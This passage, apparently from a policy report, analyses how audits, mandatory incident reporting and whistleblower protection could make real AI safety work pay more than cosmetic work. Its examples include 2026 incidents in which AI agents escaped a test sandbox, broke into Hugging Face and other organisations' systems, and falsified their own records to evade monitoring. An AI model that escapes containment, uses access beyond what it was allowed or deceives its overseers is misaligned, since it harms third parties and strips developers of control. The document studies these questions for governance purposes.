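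The pool could instead pay auditors for accurately reporting faults that its managers had planted. The managers could give auditors a model with a hidden behaviour, or add invented misconduct to a company's records, and count how much the auditors reported. This would expose lazy or lenient auditors, though an auditor who finds planted faults may still miss unfamiliar ones. A second team could also recheck matters of record, such as whether staff approved a release on the date given in the report.

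Random assignment is harder to copy. In Gujarat, dozens of audit firms competed to inspect hundreds of plants. Very few organisations can audit a frontier model, and a lottery might send experts in biological weapons to examine software that monitors coding agents. The pollution board could also punish a plant based on an honest report, whereas an AI auditor may have to rely on customers and investors to react.

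### From the September pledges to the November contracts

In September 2026, as details of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the public, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give evaluators "employee-like access".

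On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such pledges should mean. They asked companies to give evaluators full editorial control, the same access as senior staff who assess risk, and protection against retaliation, including funding that evaluators could count on after an unflattering report.

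OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Under these principles, companies would have time to fix problems before assessors published their findings, and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should control its models' dangerous abilities and stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should read the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

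The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. A rival has a motive to expose another company's cosmetic work, because it might win that company's customers, but it can rarely see inside the company. The signatories left room for a law with a line saying that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps", quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

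Two weeks later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could carry information to rivals. The two sides were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

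On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

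Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests catch faults such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it does little to help outsiders judge OpenAI.

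Apollo and Transluce have disclosed the most about their terms. Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement.

| What the open letter asked for | What the contracts provide |
|---|---|
| Redactions only for intellectual property, privacy, security and similar interests | Transluce: OpenAI may request the removal of any non-public information. Apollo: OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
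| Public release of findings | Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Candid one-to-one talks with staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who approaches it without prior approval |
| The same access as senior risk staff | Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more |
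| Direct contact with the board | Transluce's full report goes to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| No payment that depends on findings | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs |

The rule on internal models leaves a serious gap. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing models, and much of the danger may arise before release. If Transluce finds a dangerous fault only in an unreleased model, the board committee will learn of it but customers will not. The committee could order a repair, which would be valuable. But the finding would not hurt OpenAI's reputation, so it would do little to make cosmetic work less profitable.

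Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restricts some of the most useful evidence about cosmetic work. An engineer may be the only person who can report that a manager ignored a warning or chose a test because the model would pass it.

### The companies' case

Some control over publication is reasonable, since a report could expose trade secrets or help criminals get past a safeguard before the company fixes it. Screening evaluators for conflicts of interest and security risks also makes sense. A company that reviews a draft can correct mistakes. If this prevents a false alarm, the test better distinguishes real safety work from cosmetic work, as long as the company cannot suppress true findings.

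OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to more employees and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI started these evaluations voluntarily.

But he also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

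The same facts can be both trade secrets and evidence of danger, which makes the dispute hard to settle. A description of how OpenAI rewards its models might show a rival how to train a better one, and also show the public that the rewards encourage cheating. A company might ask an auditor to remove that description either to protect a trade secret or to hide the cheating. METR has already run into this problem with its heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

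The contracts offer a partial remedy. Apollo and Transluce can tell the public how restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access that OpenAI refused it. Suppose redaction lowers v from 0.5 to 0.1, but every flag it hides leads to a public notice that costs the company $200 million. The notices add about $22 million to the left side, raising it from $28 million to about $50 million, which is still too little to make real work pay. This assumes that notices appear only when the company has hidden a flag. If they are equally common in reports on safe systems, they add nothing.

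In early December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by the same date. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

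The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline, and take credit for it, before an auditor has examined anything. A deadline for the first public report would put more pressure on a company whose safety work was cosmetic.

### Other ways to choose and pay

A pooled industry levy could cover even the most thorough audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, which would cost several million dollars a year per company. An auditor paid a fixed fee from the pool would earn the same whatever it found.

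But auditors also depend on companies for access. Transluce works without pay, yet it still needs OpenAI to grant it access, and the two have not settled the details of a more complete assessment planned for early 2027. Companies might not invite back an evaluator known for harsh reports. The Gujarat auditors had a similar reason to be lenient, since plants chose whom to rehire.

An independent body would deal with this more directly if it kept a list of qualified evaluators and chose one with the right expertise for each audit. The company could object on grounds such as a conflict of interest, but it could not insist on a friendlier evaluator. Fixed terms would stop the company from dismissing an evaluator halfway through.

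Regular rotation would also prevent evaluators from growing too close to a company, but it would send people who know one company's secrets to its competitors. The proposed ban on working at two companies at once would protect those secrets better, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company. A waiting period between assignments might be a tolerable compromise, provided the pool paid evaluators while they waited.

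Auditing specific safety claims could make results easier to publish. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should examine training runs or verify developers' claims about them. OpenAI's principles define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. One claim in Apollo's pilot is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.

An auditor can publish a verdict on such a claim without publishing the evidence, so the company can still protect its training methods. The contract could require the auditor to state by a fixed date that the evidence supported the claim, that it did not, or that the auditor could not tell. If this raised v from 0.1 to 0.5, the left side would rise from $28 million to $140 million. But readers would have to trust the auditor, which makes it more important that the auditor is chosen independently.

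The company could also game the audit by choosing claims that are easy to prove. For example, proving that a committee reviews signs of misconduct is much easier than proving that models have not attempted any. Somebody other than the company should therefore choose at least some of the claims, and the published report should list any claims the auditor wanted to examine but could not.

A public oversight body could check the auditors themselves. The United States created one for financial auditors in 2002, after several accounting scandals. It decides which firms may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines them. Duflo and colleagues cite it as a reform that left auditors' basic incentives unchanged, since companies still hire and pay them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law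 did not require it.

An equivalent for AI could plant faults to test auditors and penalize those who ignored them. It could also read the unredacted reports and decide whether each deletion protected a secret or only the company's reputation, so that readers could trust that the remaining deletions were legitimate. To do any of this, it would need legal power to obtain the reports, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire people who could understand them.

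The government could also do the testing. In 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with developers under voluntary agreements. Its staff don't depend on fees from AI companies, but they rely on those companies for access and answer to a political appointee. After Trump's dispute with Anthropic, customers might reasonably wonder whether a government tester would feel free to criticise a company the president favoured, or to clear one he had attacked.

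The same doubt applies to the task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the companies, because the director of national intelligence chairs it. A more independent overseer would need a fixed term and funding from a levy set by law, so that neither the companies nor the president could easily punish it for an unwelcome finding.

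## Mandatory incident reporting

An auditor who finds a dangerous fault may be barred from publishing it by a contract the company helped write. A legal duty to report incidents gives the company less control over disclosure, because it must tell a government office when something goes badly wrong, even if it has never been audited. If the news then reaches the public, the duty raises v in the inequality.

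California passed the first such law for advanced AI in the United States in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report what it calls critical safety incidents. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law forbids misleading statements about these risks and protects some employees who report them.

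### From the event to the public

An incident can't be reported until someone notices it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but it doesn't require any particular method of monitoring their models. Automatic monitors also miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

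The company then judges whether the event meets the legal definition. If it decides the event does not, it does not have to explain its decision to the state. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they rarely know what happens inside an AI company.

The company must report a qualifying event to Cal OES, the governor's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering it. If the company finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES must review the report and may pass it to lawmakers, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but the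 law does not require anyone to investigate.

The public sees very little of what companies report. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, on the grounds that their contents could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information. Customers may not be able to tell from it which company had an incident, so an honest report under SB 53 does little to raise v. But officials who read the full reports may act on them, and some AI companies care a great deal about what officials think.

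Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The base-case loss from a public flag is a thousand times that maximum. SB 53 sets no penalty for a smaller developer that fails to report.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, including theft of or tampering with a model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury" and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July but hurt nobody, so the escape did not meet the loss-of-control definition.

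A third kind is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Under the law, "catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion. Nothing suggests that the damage at Hugging Face came close to either threshold.

The remaining kind requires no actual harm, and whether it applies here is less obvious. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The outside investigators found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own records, which looks like such deception. But the behaviour must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic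 risk".

SB 53's exclusion covers tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The law's requirement of increased catastrophic risk is probably a better reason for excluding the break-in. That reason is also debatable, because agents that can attack another company without human direction may well make a catastrophe more likely, even if this attack was nowhere near one.

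California officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He added that the state's knowledge of the summer's incidents came from voluntary disclosure. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan replied that the state would probably learn more from OpenAI's promised post-mortem than from SB 53.

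Lawmakers once expected the law to cover more. A press release from the California State Senate gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Late amendments, listed in an analysis by the California State Assembly, limited some categories to events that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Cal OES defends the narrower scope, telling Mission Local that lawmakers never meant companies to report every cybersecurity incident. A rule could cover a break-in by hundreds of agents and still exclude trivial incidents, which is a fair aim because reports of them could overwhelm a small office.

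### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally tied reporting to its own harm thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the final version uses California's definition instead, so the Hugging Face break-in would raise the same doubts there. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, and the reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

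Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions and enforcement as nearly identical, but Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor. An auditor with access to internal records might find an incident the company should have reported, which would make the reporting duty harder to ignore.

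The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "serious incident", which includes death, breaches of fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. For high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, the provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

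The break-in might have fitted the EU definition more easily, because "serious harm to property" has no billion-dollar threshold. But the EU's rules mainly cover models on the European market, and one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. Sidhu and colleagues also note that the EU definition, like most of California's, leaves out near misses.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

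### Who told the public first

Without a legal duty, the public learned of the main incidents of 2026 in several different ways.

| Incident | When the company found it | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| An OpenAI model escapes a test environment and posts to GitHub, a site for sharing code | By 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI |
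| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website, May | Unclear | Late summer | Reuters |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during tests | Late July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A Claude model enters a fourth organisation's systems, January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |

Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI connected the break-in to its models. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

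OpenAI went public a day later. If SB 53 had covered the break-in, the reporting deadline would have been 4 August, so the law would not have made OpenAI disclose it any sooner. The law might have prompted disclosure of the German website incident, which Mission Local says was not disclosed until Reuters reported it.

An earlier report about the warning signs would have been more useful. OpenAI's staff saw agents with forbidden internet access around 26 May and responded to another alert on 27 June. Under a rule that covered near misses, a 15-day deadline would have required a report on the May events by 10 June, a month before the break-in. A report on the June alert would have been due by 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems, or by 30 June under New York's 72-hour deadline. The regulator might not have understood the alert any better than OpenAI's own responders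 did.

Public disclosure clearly helped another company find incidents of its own. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that her company had searched about 141,000 of its test logs because of OpenAI's announcement, and had found its first three cases that way. Some of the organisations that Claude entered had names very similar to those of the made-up targets in the test. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to Sacramento, Anthropic might not have looked.

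Other companies' silence is much harder to interpret. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed no similar events, but warned that this didn't mean none had happened. Meta disclosed one within weeks.

### The company that looks hardest

The central flaw in incident reporting as a check on safety work is that companies with careful monitoring of their models find and report more incidents. A public that counts reports may therefore punish them for looking. Anthropic found three break-ins when it searched its logs, while a competitor that had never searched would have had no known break-ins to report.

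If mandatory reporting doubles v to 0.5 in the base case, the left side of the inequality rises from $40 million to $80 million and real safety work breaks even. But reports could also make safe systems look dangerous if the public treats every minor incident as serious. If this raises f, the chance of flagging a safe system, from 0.2 to 0.5, the test separation drops to 0.1 and the left side falls to $20 million, half its value without mandatory reporting.

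This calculation is still too optimistic, because it raises f for every company. Suppose only the companies that do real work look hard enough to find the minor incidents. Of 100 such companies, 35 of the 70 with safe systems and 18 of the 30 with unsafe systems receive a flag. That makes 53 flags, compared with 48 for 100 companies that do cosmetic work. Real work now increases a company's expected losses by $25 million, on top of its extra cost.

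An incident rate seems fairer than a count. Abraham, Chen and colleagues explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) that the number of recorded incidents depends on how often systems fail, how much people use them and how likely anyone is to report a failure. California requires self-driving car companies to report collisions and also records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile.

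Car crashes can be counted per mile driven, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent unit for general-purpose models. Anthropic's first search found one break-in for every 47,000 logs, and its later, much wider search found one for every 120 million transcripts. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the first search covered the cybersecurity tests, where break-ins were most likely. A company that wanted to look safe could lower its reported rate by adding millions of harmless chats to the total.

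### Pilots, hospitals and polluters

Aviation has faced the same difficulty for decades. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain ridge near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

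Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report such near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives the fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA has received roughly two million reports, so people clearly will admit mistakes under these terms. The total is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, and NASA cautions against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is.

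American hospitals show how much a reporting system can miss. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that hospitals' incident systems had captured only 14 percent of the cases of harm that doctors identified in a sample of patient records. In about six out of ten cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report. A 2025 study by the same office found that hospitals still failed to capture about half of the harm. A hospital with few reports may therefore be safe, or its staff may not be reporting harm. The inspectors could tell the difference only because they had checked a sample of records themselves.

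Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had started to inspect these facilities less, and the results suggest that this was mostly justified.

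*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by the same researchers, examined when industrial facilities keep their promises to regulate themselves, using facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. The facilities chose whether to make these promises, so some of the difference may come from managers who already meant to improve.

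Judging by the evidence from environmental regulation, leniency toward companies that report their own violations works best when those companies already behave fairly well and know that an inspector may come anyway. This is a problem for AI, where governments have asked for self-reporting with little surveillance to back it up.

### Reporting rules that punish care less

A near-miss rule would cover events such as a model gaining forbidden internet access or evading a monitor, even if nothing worse followed. The regulator could promise not to penalise a company for a near miss that it reported promptly and fixed. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system of this kind.

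Copying aviation's anonymity would be difficult. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of 1,200 agents sharing a message board would have narrowed the source to those few. The regulator could instead share the technical details with other developers' security teams and delay publication. That would keep minor incidents from harming careful companies, so f would stay low. It would have no effect on v, so serious incidents would still need a public report naming the company.

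A duty to monitor addresses the flaw more directly, because a company can no longer keep its record clean by not looking for incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to add such a duty to SB 53, a law it had opposed. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this change, because it was already expanding its own monitoring and the duty would impose similar costs on its competitors.

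If every company looked equally hard for incidents, careful ones would no longer stand out for finding more. But a company could technically comply with the rule by using a monitor that catches almost nothing. The regulator would have to test the monitors with planted misconduct, or reread a random sample of logs as the hospital inspectors did with patients' records.

Publishing the causes of incidents instead of counts would help the public distinguish careless companies from vigilant ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but readers could learn little from that number about which developer was safest. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth. Independent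 researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. They would ask what the model was trying to do, whether particular training had encouraged it, and whether the planned fix would remove the cause.

Such an investigation needs access to the models, transcripts, training data and staff, and METR expects that it could take weeks or months. OpenAI's 37-page post-mortem, which Fortune (2026) covered on 26 August, took about five weeks from the first announcement. A short factual notice could come out before the full findings. If publishing the causes raised t to 0.7 and lowered f to 0.1, while v stayed at 0.5, the left side would reach $120 million and real work would be clearly more profitable than cosmetic work. Those values are optimistic, because OpenAI and the outside investigators read many of the same records and still disagreed about the agents' goals.

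All of these rules give companies a reason to hide incidents, so the penalty for concealment matters. Suppose news of an incident would cost a company $100 million, and a concealed incident has a one in five chance of coming out anyway. Concealment then costs 0.2 × ($100 million + the fine) on average, and reporting is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $400 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. The law does reduce the temptation to conceal by keeping reports confidential, since a confidential report costs the company little. A law that made reports public would need a far stronger deterrent.

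A fine need not be enormous to deter concealment. If four in five concealed incidents came to light, just over $25 million would be enough. Regulators who reread logs could make discovery more likely, and so could employees, who often know about an incident before outsiders do.

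## Protected disclosure by staff

An engineer at an AI company may know that managers overruled the safety team, or that nobody ran a test the company had promised. Some staff also know that executives privately doubted a claim they made in public. Such doubt often distinguishes cosmetic work from an honest mistake. No test of the finished model could reveal any of this, and doubts voiced in a meeting may leave no record for an auditor to find.

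Suppose employees would flag 80 percent of unsafe systems, because they know where the weaknesses are, and would wrongly flag 20 percent of safe ones. If they could speak freely, their warnings might reach the public 40 percent of the time. With the other base-case values unchanged, the left side of the inequality becomes

**0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × $1,000 million = $96 million**

The left side exceeds the $80 million extra cost of real safety work over cosmetic work, so real work would pay. But if fear of dismissal cuts v to 0.1, the left side drops to $24 million, less than in the base case. Real work pays only if v is above one in three, so whether it pays depends heavily on whether employees think it is safe to talk.

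### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but an engineer who expects a model to escape from its test environment usually can't name a law that this would break. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. A federal statute protects people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they are government employees. New York is unusual among the states in giving private-sector staff similar protection.

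Other dangerous industries have broader protections. The San Francisco Public Press compared the laws for aviation, cars and railways and found that they protect employees and contractors who report a safety hazard, even if it breaks no rule. But those industries have had decades to agree on what counts as a hazard, such as a cracked rail that an inspector can see, while AI safety researchers have no agreed signs of danger.

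A legislature can avoid part of this problem by turning safety promises into legal duties. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an employee who reports that the company skipped a promised test is reporting a breach of the law and doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. This is useful against cosmetic work, much of which consists of promises that nobody keeps, but the company can respond by writing a framework so vague that it is hard to break.

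### The dispute over equity at OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI expected departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. William Saunders, another former researcher, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to tell anyone they had signed it. According to Sayidali and her co-authors, OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

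In June of that year, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they had called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. They may have been held back by the agreements or had nothing specific to tell, and readers could not find out which.

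In an interview with Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. If so, the safety research that outsiders could read had already been filtered in the company's favour. Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*).

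### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted the company as saying that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" but did not say exactly what the three had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

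The researchers' accounts differ from the company's and from one another.

- Korbak was the technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had told METR or when, and gave him nothing in writing.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. He said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and says he removed sensitive details from material before he passed it on.
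- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for her job and said she could not get the IT department to remove it. In the version that Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, gives, she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, considers it significant that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord and promised to work with an external auditor. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't show what the three did. An AI company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, even if that person has sincere worries about safety. OpenAI could have given each of the three a written account of the breach and let an independent person check it against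 the evidence. This would have protected the company's secrets and made its explanation much easier to believe.

SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is fully accurate. It protects certain staff who take their concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people with authority inside the company, and METR is none of these. Other Californian law may offer him more protection. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that the state's courts have long let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy.

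The effect on v depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on what happened. Wang's message to former colleagues was that "you could be next, without being told why". Staff who don't know which disclosures are allowed will probably avoid outside evaluators altogether, instead of withholding only what is forbidden. They may even stop passing on information that OpenAI wants the evaluators to have.

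Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

### Resigning in public

An employee who resigns no longer has to fear dismissal, though confidentiality agreements and equity can still keep them quiet. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior figures publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a letter in which he warned that "the world is in peril".

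Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had far more impact. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that three senators were negotiating a safety bill largely because of the resignation. In October, the speaker of New York's city council invited Coxon to testify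 while the council was considering its own AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

In the terms of the inequality, Coxon's warning had a v close to 1 but very little test separation. He accused both companies of much the same thing, so a customer could not use his posts to decide which of them did more real safety work. The customer would need more mundane facts, such as which test a team skipped and who approved it, but confidentiality agreements cover those facts. His resignation may still make cosmetic work less profitable indirectly, if it leads to laws that let employees safely disclose them.

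### Who may tell what, and to whom

The main protections differ in all these respects.

| | SB 53 (California) | EU whistleblower directive, for AI | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff responsible for the most serious risks; other employees only for breaches of law | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Current and former employees, and probably contractors |
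| What | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A "substantial and specific" danger, or a breach of law |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The employer or the authorities; in some cases the public | The employer or the federal government |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees; damages not spelled out | Set by national law; the employer must justify its action | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

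SB 53 gives its fullest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" before any harm has occurred, but only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. An employee who is certain that a model will kill 40 people therefore can't rely on this part of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large.

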